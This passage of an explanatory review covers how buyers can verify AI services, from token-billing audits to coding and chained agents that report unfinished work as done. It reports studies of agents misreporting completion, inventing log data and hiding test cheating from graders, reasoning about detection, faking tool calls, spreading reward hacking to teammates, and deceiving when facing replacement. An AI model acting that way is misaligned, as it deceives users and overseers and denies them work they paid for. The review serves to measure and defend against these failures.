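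*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that inflated counts could pass CoIn, PALACE and the statistical test for visible text, because all three rely on evidence the provider supplies. The paper calls for attestation, cryptographic proofs or re-execution by a third party.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TOKENPROV, a prototype that follows the first two of these suggestions. It is meant for agents that reach models through a broker, where a bill can be wrong even if every receipt in it is genuine. Suppose a job involves two calls, one costing 2 cents and the other 5. The broker could bill the second receipt twice, leave out the first and collect 10 cents instead of 7. An auditor who checked each receipt separately would not detect the overcharge.

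TOKENPROV therefore has both parties sign a record each time a call passes from the agent's software to the broker, and from the broker to the provider. Either party can send its copy directly to the auditor, who matches the calls the provider accepted with the receipts in the bill, one to one. To show that a receipt's token count, including hidden reasoning, is correct, the provider either uses secure hardware or commits to the details of the calculation and proves them later if audited.

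With signed receipts, the system ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. The auditor rejected all 1,600 test attacks. However, the speed figures don't include the processing needed to prove each count, and a signature alone shows only who reported the count. The auditor also can't detect a call if everyone who has a record of it withholds that record.

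### What tests of real services have found

In these experiments, researchers played the part of a dishonest provider. They showed that providers have an incentive to overcharge and a way to do it, but not that any company does. A provider that misreports tokens breaks its contract and risks its reputation, which may be enough to deter a large company. Artola Velasco and colleagues respond that firms in other industries have taken such risks, as when carmakers falsified emissions data, and that many smaller AI providers have less reputation to lose.

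Three studies of live services found charges or behaviour that buyers would not expect, but none showed a provider reporting tokens that its model never processed.

Lin and colleagues compared what ten gateways charged for a set of GPT-4o conversations with the published price of the tokens they reported. Eight charged the right amount, and two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. Those two overcharged per token, but the comparison used the gateways' own token counts, so it could not show whether the counts were true. All ten reported input counts within about 2.5% of the official API's. But one of the eight that charged the right amount reported 365,000 output tokens for conversations that took 201,000 at the official API. Longer answers, a different model or a false count could each explain the difference.

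Wu and colleagues found a clearer discrepancy in input tokens, which are easier to compare because the buyer knows what it sent. For identical requests, five of their 20 relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. If a relay charged $5 per million tokens for all the extra tokens, each request would cost 2 to 30 cents more.

At six relays, the researchers could also read the account balance before and after the test. The charges matched the reported tokens to the cent, and at one relay they included the surplus. A customer who checked only the invoice against the usage record would have found no error. But the relay may have added long instructions of its own, in which case the model did process the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues could not determine the cause and do not accuse anyone of malice.

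*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for padding, in which the provider secretly makes the model write more. The audit assumes that the token counts are accurate. It sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. A normal model writes much more the second time, but an already padded answer has less room to grow. Each question scores one point if the answer grows by 60% or less, and two if it doesn't grow at all. The audit flags a service if its three highest question scores add up to at least three.

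In tests on four open-weight models, the audit flagged fewer than 2% of honest services on average. It then flagged seven of 15 real services. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 15 honest services would almost never produce seven flags at a 2% error rate. But the error rate may be higher for models that the researchers did not test. Two of the 20 questions can be enough for a flag, and a model that naturally gives full answers might well fail to lengthen two of them. Chen and colleagues also count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even if the provider meant to improve them.

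## Coding agents that report unfinished work as done

A customer can receive a false report about the work itself even when the provider runs the right model and bills the right number of tokens. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which edit a program's files, run commands and tests, and then write a summary of what they did. This summary is a success signal from the same agent that did the work, and a developer who hands over a long task may read little else before accepting the code.

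Yang and colleagues studied false summaries in real projects. They used SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents. The developers had chosen to publish these logs alongside their code.

### From 1,221 objections to 339 claims

The study required cases in which a report was clearly wrong, so it built on *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). For that paper, Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported the state of its own work.

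Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of these misreporting cases. They kept a case only if the developer had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. They compared each claim with the commands, file changes and test results in the log. For 56 claims the records could not settle the matter. The researchers sorted the other 339 into eleven subtypes:

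| What the report got wrong | Subtypes (number of claims) | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A required part was missing (110); the code failed under a condition it should have handled (71); a real edit or test served as proof of something further (56) | 69.3% |
| Observations | The result of a check (21); what the agent did, or when (13); a quantity (11) | 13.3% |
| Explanations | A guess about a cause, stated as fact (25); a wrong rule about how a tool behaves (17) | 12.4% |
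| Source of the evidence | Wrong feature or component (13); wrong version (12); wrong origin of information (3) | 8.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. The shares cover only errors that a developer noticed and the agent admitted. Developers soon notice when a feature doesn't work, but they may never recount a list, so overstated success could make up a smaller share of all false claims than of those counted here.

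### Genuine signals attached to the wrong claim

In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before they accept it. The code behind the request was in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to a new branch of the main project instead of the branch in the fork that the pull request tracked. The developer saw that the request still showed conflicts and asked why. The agent tried another branch name, which didn't help, before it found the fork and uploaded the code there.

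In another case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its output showed an older version of the code. The old program was still running, and the new one had not started.

Unlike a carrier that fakes an answered call, these agents had real signals, since the tests did pass and the service was healthy. But the agents used them to support the wrong claims. A developer who asked for proof could have received 225 genuine test results without learning that the report was false. It would have helped more to ask which copy of the code the tests covered and which version the health check described.

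An agent can also discard the part of a result that matters. One agent ran a code checker called Biome, kept only the output line showing that 236 files had been checked, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line even when there are errors.

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases until the problem was settled or the developer moved on. On average, this took 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median activity time was 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32. Developers lost more time than this, because the figures exclude the pauses in which they read, tested and typed. They expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, although the broken software was probably part of the reason.

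### How common false reports are

To estimate prevalence, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports that fit the study, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

The 37% is not a task failure rate, because a report on finished work counts if it gets one number wrong, and an unsupported claim may still be true. But a report counts as clean if the researchers did not pick out its doubtful claims or could not judge them. The sample also leaves out private company code, and abandoned sessions may have left no logs. Tang and colleagues, who used the same collection, report that its sessions date from January to April 2026 and that Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses they analysed. Newer models may behave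 differently.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of developers' objections, even as objections became rarer overall. But the growth was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone. Part of the rise may come from an increase in command-line sessions during the study, since misreporting is more common in them.

Public complaints are a less reliable measure of frequency. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from Reddit communities that discuss AI and used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 10.3% of these, an agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making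 progress.

The researchers then described the failures to 73 experienced users. The number of users who had encountered each failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Users tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. They rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice, and users cannot complain about false reports they never discover.

Fifteen of the 17 participants who rated the problem had seen an agent give in to a user despite the evidence. An agent's admission is therefore weak proof that its report was wrong, and Yang and colleagues had good reason to check the records too.

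### Comparing the claim with the database

A better method is to check the system that the agent should have changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In one, tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program then compares the final state of the system with the correct one, checking, for example, that a required refund was issued.

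Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of these the agent told the customer that it had done the job. It did so in 45% to 48% of failed runs at the airline and the shop, but in only 3% at the telephone company.

A customer who reads "done" needs to know instead what share of such messages are false. The airline and the shop together had about 600 false reports of success and 4,538 successful runs. If the agents also reported success in every successful run, about 12% of their success reports were false.

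In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could also check the outcome. An agent has less opportunity to make a false report if the customer can reply that the phone still doesn't work. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has only one such set of tasks, with 15 false reports, and those tasks differ from the rest in other ways too.

AppWorld tests agents on personal apps for email, payments and music. Each agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, agents marked 1,425 (75.8%) as "success". The models were old, such as GPT-4o. The figure covers only two of the four agent designs. The other two wrote "success" whenever they finished, so their status didn't show whether the task had succeeded.

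When a company asks an agent to review every file before a release, the review is the only product, so there is no final state to inspect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks of this kind and recorded which files they read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The agent claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

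The researchers had also planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had read at least part of every file missed 32%. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary work.

### Training, lost context or deception

It is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to falsify a report knowingly, and several explanations of false reports do not require such knowledge.

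Training is the most widely suspected cause. During training, a grader scores the model's attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the grader relies on the model's final report without checking the work, a false claim of success can score as well as a true one. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. Yang and colleagues mention a similar effect in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the tools agents use. It learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate.

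*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests the same cause. It draws mostly on its author's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These models tended to skip the parts of a task that were hard to check and then present the whole task as finished. When the author asked directly whether they had completed the instructions, they typically answered that they had not.

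None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment, which would train two otherwise identical models with different graders. As a remedy, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that, and 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. Without a version that lacked the extra training for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the remedy helped.

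Lost context explains less of the misreporting. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and in a long session it may lose track of earlier instructions or results. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of all their episodes to lost context, although they could not determine the cause of 48% of the misreporting episodes. In the Redwood essay, Opus 4.5 often reported a task finished just before its context ran out, but Opus 4.6 tended to do so well before the limit. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the files fitted into every model's context window, so lack of room does not explain why some went unread.

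An agent may also accept a tool's false report of success. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable answer. When the tool reported an error, the model never misreported the result under the main set of instructions. When the tool returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out, the model misreported 45.3% of the time, nearly always by presenting a value it did not have. Across all eight kinds of failure, the rate was 14.1%. It fell to 0.9% when the researchers required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Such a simple requirement would probably not have stopped planned deception.

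Other findings look more like deception. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents gave a confident answer after finding nothing ("Dose found: None" in the logs). Some agents wrote the missing medical record themselves, saved it under the requested file name and analysed it as if they had downloaded it.

The reports that come closest to deliberate falsification are from an experiment that varied what the agent was told about how its report would be used. *why do models task game*, a research post from August 2026, describes a guessing game in which the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B could cheat by opening the file that held the secret number. When the researchers told it that a grader would inspect the log of its guesses, it cheated about as often as before, but in 26 of 45 cheating runs it put invented data into the log. In another version, it had to summarize its method for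 the grader. In 46 of the 50 runs in which it cheated, the summary described a legitimate search and left out the file. Its written reasoning also included discussion of whether anyone would detect the cheating.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds, but the test computer gave erratic timings. The researchers reran the final step 100 times, and in 38 of the reruns the model reported a measurement it had never obtained. Its reasoning included the remark that the program should be fast enough on a stable system, but no plan to mislead.

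A model may deceive without writing down a plan, because it may not write down everything that affects its answer. It may also make a false report without intending to deceive, even when its log contains the truth, if it failed to use what it had read. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of AI deception read too much into behaviour because they lack experiments that isolate the cause of that behaviour.

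Even an experiment can leave it unclear whether a model cheated deliberately or through poor judgement. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that copied test answers into its program but stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The post attributes the copying to poor judgement. But the notes may have led the model to expect an inspection, which would also deter deliberate cheating.

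The cause matters to a buyer because it affects which remedy will work. A required status line helps a model that overlooks failures, but it may not help with a model like GPT-OSS-120B, which falsified the record that the grader was going to read.

### Checking the work and tying claims to records

The most reliable check is to inspect the place where the work should have taken effect. The developer can open the pull request's page to see whether the new code is there, and she can query the live service's server for the version it is running. Neither check depends on the agent's account, though somebody has to know what the correct state looks like. Benchmark designers write this down in advance, but a developer often works it out along the way.

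Yang and colleagues suggest that agents should also make their reports easier to check by stating, with each claim of success, the version of the code, the test conditions, the record that supports the claim and anything still unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it should start normally, but it froze the next time the user tried it. Under this suggestion, the agent would have reported that it had used a simulated client and that nobody had yet tried the real program.

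In *AgentSWE*, six reports on newly built agents contained claims that the records did not support. Four of the six contained assurances about code that had never run in its final form. A program could catch such cases by comparing the delivered files with the last version that ran.

### FaithDetector

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on the model GPT-6 Astra, checks a whole report in this way. It receives the report, the log up to that point and instructions based on the eleven subtypes. It picks out the claims that can be checked against the log, compares them with the records and gives a verdict on each, with the evidence. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

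They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims found, of about 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall (share of such claims found) | 86.98% | 59.71% |

About one in five claims in this sample was false or unsupported. As with audits of model providers, a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false where such claims are rarer. If only 5% of claims were false or unsupported, about a third of the alarms would be false. The researchers also warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's results.

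Advani's results for AI judges were much worse. Five models read tau2-bench conversations and had to tell false successes from real ones. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence. A simple program trained on word patterns scored about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were wrong.

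These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because Advani used older models and asked for a verdict on the whole task, whereas FaithDetector checks one claim at a time.

### When the agent's log is not independent evidence

FaithDetector relies on the agent's log, and the agent influences much of what the log contains:

| Evidence | Who produces it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
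| Final summary | The agent | It can contain any claim |
| Notes and files | Often the agent | GPT-OSS-120B invented guesses in its log |
| Output of commands | The tool, but the agent chooses the command | An agent filtered Biome's output down to one harmless line |
| Live system | The end point | A healthy service may be running the old version |

Command output is good evidence only if software outside the agent's control records it. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs showed clear signs of faked tool calls. A detector that relied on those logs could have approved claims about actions that never happened.

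Even an accurate log ends when the agent stops working. If a new version of a service crashes ten minutes after the agent reports that it started, the log will still support that report. The log also doesn't show whether the work reached a system that the agent never queried.

If the company that sells the agent also stores the logs and runs the detector, it handles the evidence used to test its own agent's report. A buyer can avoid this by running the agent on its own computers and recording the commands there. This is especially useful if other agents will build on the report without repeating the work.

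Developers may also want to use a detector in training, to reward agents for accurate reports. Yang and colleagues warn that agents could then learn to evade it. A developer is more likely to notice this evasion by keeping one detector out of training and regularly comparing its verdicts with those of the live system.

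## False completion reports in chains of agents and tools

A developer who doubts a coding agent's summary can usually open the agent's log. But an agent that hires another company's agent often has only that agent's report to base its next step on. Yang and colleagues warn that errors in one agent's work report can carry over into another agent's work. This could happen at several points in the dental clinic's job of cancelling 200 appointments.

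### What each hand-over leaves out

The scheduling agent coordinates the job. It finds the 200 patients in the clinic's diary and hires the messaging agent, which pays the text-message service.

| Hand-over | Passed on | Lost | What the scheduling agent could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent to messaging agent | 200 names and numbers, and the news to send | Which patients are due first, and which numbers are landlines | Whether all 200 entries arrived |
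| Messaging agent to text service | 200 numbers and a text | The deadline | The list of texts sent, if it can read the account |
| Text service to messaging agent | 200 replies of "accepted" | What the phone networks did with each text | Delivery receipts, if the messaging agent forwards them |
| Messaging agent to scheduling agent | "Completed" | The 200 separate replies | A few patients, or confirmations on the clinic's website |

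Only the check in the last row is independent. The receipts come from the service that earns on them.

Omitting information from instructions can do as much damage as omitting it from reports. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has its own memory and can use only the tools its role allows, so it has to put everything the next agent needs into a message. A message with too little information may cause the next agent to fail, and one with too much may mislead it. Many models could do the individual steps, but success fell markedly on whole tasks that required several hand-overs. The researchers scored operational tasks by comparing the company's databases before and after and checking what the agents had done, rather than relying on what the agents said.

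Many coordinators make no such comparison. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes a schematic coordinator that treats a task as complete because the agent declared it complete. This lets the work continue but adds no evidence about the outcome.

Errors also become harder to recognise as agents rework them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in a four-agent chain that wrote financial reports. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates a rise of 8.3% from that figure, the third attributes the rise to supply-chain disruptions, and the fourth, which has no source documents, approves the text. GPT-4o spotted 72% of the planted errors in the first agent's output but only 51% in the last agent's.

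In another test, 60.7% of the errors survived with no checks, 58.4% with a check at the end, and 16.2% with a check after every hand-over. The test's design explains part of the gap between the last two figures, because no agent came after the end check to correct any errors it flagged. The checks also compared numbers with reference data, which a coordinator often lacks. Even so, the first check caught 75% of the errors, which suggests that a coordinator with limited time should check early.

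### A request accepted, an action attempted, an effect achieved

The text service accepts a request when it queues the text, attempts the action when it sends the text to a phone network, and achieves the effect when the text appears on the patient's phone. The service can therefore correctly report "accepted" for a text that never arrives.

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) measured this difference in a live service that stores files at several sites. They told agents running on seven models to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. Some agents gave the site's display name instead of the internal identifier the service needed. The service accepted the call and its health indicators stayed green, but no copy appeared.

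A program outside the agent's session checked the site every three seconds for 30 seconds. The file did not arrive in time in 23 of 56 runs without a planted fault, and the agent reported success in 21 of those 23. The researchers then delayed transfers by 35 seconds, so that no copy could arrive before the 30-second deadline. Agents still reported success in 37 of 56 runs. The standard instructions didn't mention the deadline, so some of these reports may have been false only until the file arrived.

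The researchers then let the program decide whether a task was complete. It returned one of three verdicts:

- **Fulfilled:** it saw the required state before the deadline.
- **Violated:** it could read the state, but the requirement was not met in time.
- **Not determined:** it could not read enough to decide.

A failed reading never counted as success. After a violation, the program used the records to choose a remedy. If the agent had named the wrong site, it tried again with the right identifier. If the request was correct but the service was slow, the program waited and checked again. All the healthy tasks in this test eventually completed, and delayed tasks that stayed unresolved ended as "unverified" instead of "done".

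Somebody has to write down the required state in advance, and the program checks nothing else. If the clinic requires only that 200 texts arrive, a text with the wrong date will pass.

### How a false "done" prevents a retry

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish the response an agent receives from the effect of its action. They were mainly concerned with duplicates. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that simply tries again pays twice. Their procedure works roughly like this:

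1. The agent sends the request with an idempotency key, a code that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it.
2. If the response is "success", the procedure stops.
3. If the response is a definite failure, the procedure stops and reports it.
4. If the response is unclear, for example because it never came, a separate check reads the actual state. The agent tries again only if the effect is missing.

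This prevents double payments, but a false success ends the procedure at step 2, before the check in step 4, so it gets less scrutiny than a lost reply. The same paper lists partial success as a common fault, in which a service carries out only part of a request but still returns a success code.

Suppose 20 of the clinic's 200 texts fail and a second text service could reach 90% of those patients. If the first service reports the failures, the scheduling agent uses the second one, 18 more patients get the message, and the receptionist calls the last two. If the first service reports success, none of the 20 get the message and they all turn up.

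An agent could catch false reports about a file or a database entry by checking its state after every reported success, which takes one more query per action. For a text message, the agent can usually read only the text service's own record, so the clinic still needs confirmations from patients.

### Ten subtasks with a 5% risk each

A small risk at each step adds up. Suppose a job has ten subtasks, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false report that nobody detects. The chance that a job contains at least one is

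1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With twenty subtasks it is 64%. To keep a ten-subtask job below 5%, the risk for each subtask would have to be about 0.5%.

The 5% is only an example, and independence is a strong assumption because subtasks often share a model or a tool. If all ten subtasks depend on one text service that goes wrong in 5% of jobs, only those jobs contain false reports, but each contains ten. Advani found that agents reported between 13% and 89% of their failed tasks as successes, depending on the model. A job that runs entirely on one of the worse models will probably contain several false reports.

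One false report may also make the next more likely. The table assumes, for illustration, that the risk is 5% until the first false report and 50% for every subtask after it:

| Relation between the subtasks | Jobs with at least one false report | Average number per job |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.5 |
| One shared cause | 5% | 0.5 |
| Risk rises to 50% after the first | 40% | 1.4 |

In the last row, the share of affected jobs is the same as with independent risks, but an affected job contains about 3.5 false reports on average instead of 1.25. A coordinator that finds one false report should therefore look for others.

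### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether accepting one agent's cheat changes what other agents do.

Each agent received a programming problem and some tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of teammates' code. An automatic checker usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so the label on cheating code falsely signalled success to the whole team.

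These results come from several experiments with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The 94% and 4% come from teams whose members produced the record themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Vaid therefore also planted records and varied one feature at a time. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, Luna's rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

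Luna's starting rate is high, at 44% (30 of 68 agents working alone), because those agents had read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when they had an empty record and had not read that sentence.

Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission. When the record included one more line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. That is still high, but a teammate's cheat also shows other agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test. This probably explains why many agents copied cheats labeled "rejected".

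Warnings helped most before the cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent warned the team in its chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that had been accepted. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

The habit of cheating mostly stayed within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting a new agent for each subtask may therefore limit the spread of cheating.

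Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time otherwise. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

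The experiments do not show how often this happens in commercial chains. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Agents in a commercial chain may also see much less of each other's work.

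The first cheat can also arise without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the checker. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques.

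A coordinating agent that accepts a false report can thus do more than pass on one bad result. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record also helps.

### Tools that return success after failing

A tool is usually ordinary software, and it can falsely signal success without any AI. Web services answer each request with a status code, and 200 means "OK". According to *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), a service may return 200 with a message such as "Service under maintenance", which agents often treat as the final answer.

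In other cases the response contains no hint of a problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with slightly wrong requests. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for all records, which in the worst case was 691 times too high. Some silently dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, or returned fewer records than requested. Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

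*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 biology tools. It traced 52 to the databases' interfaces and 25 to the wrappers, the software that connects an agent to an interface. In a typical failure, a tool returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records". The study selected tools whose documentation already suggested problems, so the count doesn't show how common such failures are.

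Agents mostly accept these responses as correct. Dip and colleagues gave seven open-weight models a catalogue with planted silent faults, and the models reported a wrong count in 74% of runs. A warning that the result had failed a check only reduced this to 70%, even though 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate of wrong answers fell to 18%, ranging from 0% to 59% across models.

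In the most reliable remedy, the harness (the program that runs the agent's tool calls) withheld any count that failed the check, rather than leaving that decision to the model. Wrong answers fell to 1.7%, and on three newer commercial models they fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. The agents mostly avoided wrong answers by giving no count, so the equivalent in the clinic example would be "we don't know who got the text".

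The check itself uses simple arithmetic. For two conditions A and B,

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A).

Suppose a catalogue contains 100 liver samples, of which 60 are human. A working tool returns 60 for "liver and human" and 40 for "liver and not human", which add up to 100. If the tool ignores the second condition, it returns 100 both times, and the harness can detect the error because the counts add up to 200. But this is not an independent check, because all the numbers come from the same tool and a dishonest vendor could return false counts that add up correctly.

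Hiding the failure matters because models handle visible failures well, as the earlier tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash showed. Sethi and colleagues, who ran those tests, also examined the standard instructions of nine software frameworks for building agents and found no guidance on what the model should do when a tool fails. A model passed on a value with a warning that it might be unreliable in only one of 5,111 responses, so the next agent in a chain would receive the value without that warning.

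Checking the raw tool output can also help. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a second model compared the agent's work with structured tool outputs, which reduced invented answers and helped more agents recover correctly.

### Simulated tools that learned to announce success

Training can also produce false success messages, as it did in Qwen-AgentWorld, the tool simulator mentioned in the section on coding agents. Developers can use the simulator to train agents without running every real system. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), its developers' own report, an AI judge gave the simulator higher scores for phrases including "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated".

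The developers began using programs that test correctness directly to set part of the reward, had the judge require exact matches for content with only one right answer, and made the format stricter so that the judge couldn't see the simulator's reasoning.

If the phrases had remained, agents trained on the simulator would have practised with tools that reported success too readily. The agents might then have learned to trust such messages, or to stop checking after receiving one. The report does not say that this happened. Real tools are seldom trained on a judge's scores, but a vendor could have the same problem if it builds a language model into its tool and trains the model on ratings of its replies.

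### The model's aims and the operator's revenue

In January 2026 Rauba and colleagues argued that developers should treat systems with several agents as principal-agent problems. Their argument requires conflicting goals as well as the unequal information described earlier. As evidence of such conflict, they cite simulations in which models deceived people, for instance when the models learned they were about to be replaced.

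They compare this behaviour to the two standard problems in economics. A model that hides its faults until a company deploys it is a case of hidden information, like a used car with a concealed defect. A model that secretly works against its instructions after deployment is a case of hidden action. The comparison is useful because economists have studied remedies for both, including audits, reputation systems and payments that reward effort.

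One objection is that software agents may have no interests of their own, such as earning a bonus or keeping a customer. Rauba and colleagues answer a related objection, that models may not be rational actors. They reply that developers train models to optimise an objective, so the assumption of rationality may fit models better than people.

That answer is incomplete, because training a model on one objective doesn't establish that it will pursue that objective in use, let alone respond to a fee. Vaid's agents received no money, and a label in a file changed their behaviour. The simulations that Rauba and colleagues cite suggest that models can act against their instructions, but they provide little evidence about ordinary jobs such as sending texts.

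Distinguishing the model from its operator strengthens the argument. The company that runs the messaging agent earns money on each task marked "completed". It also chooses the model, writes its instructions, and decides what "completed" means and whether to pay for delivery checks. The company can therefore profit from false reports even if the model has no aims.

Suppose the operator charges $10 a job, and 10% of its "completed" reports are false. A check that found them all would cost $2 per job and lead to refunds averaging $1 per job. The operator therefore earns $3 more per job by not checking, as long as customers don't notice. This can happen without anyone telling the model to lie or knowing which reports are false.

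The separation also shows which remedies can work. Fees, legal liability and deposits affect the operator, while training and clearer instructions affect the model. If the clinic's software company ran every agent in the chain, the conflict over fees between agents would disappear, but its models could still misreport their work. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a contract with a model would be, but a contract with the company that operates the model is an ordinary one.

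None of these studies documents deliberate fraud by a tool vendor or the operator of a subcontracted agent, but they mostly examined faults and model behaviour, and Orzechowski and colleagues explicitly excluded deliberate evasion from their tests. The closest evidence concerns the resellers described earlier, which sold access to GPT-5 but returned answers resembling those of a much smaller model.

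The databases that Dip and colleagues tested are mostly free public services, which gain nothing from a wrong count. A commercial vendor that charges for each successful call could have the same fault and would lose revenue by fixing it.

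## Customer service agents paid per resolved conversation

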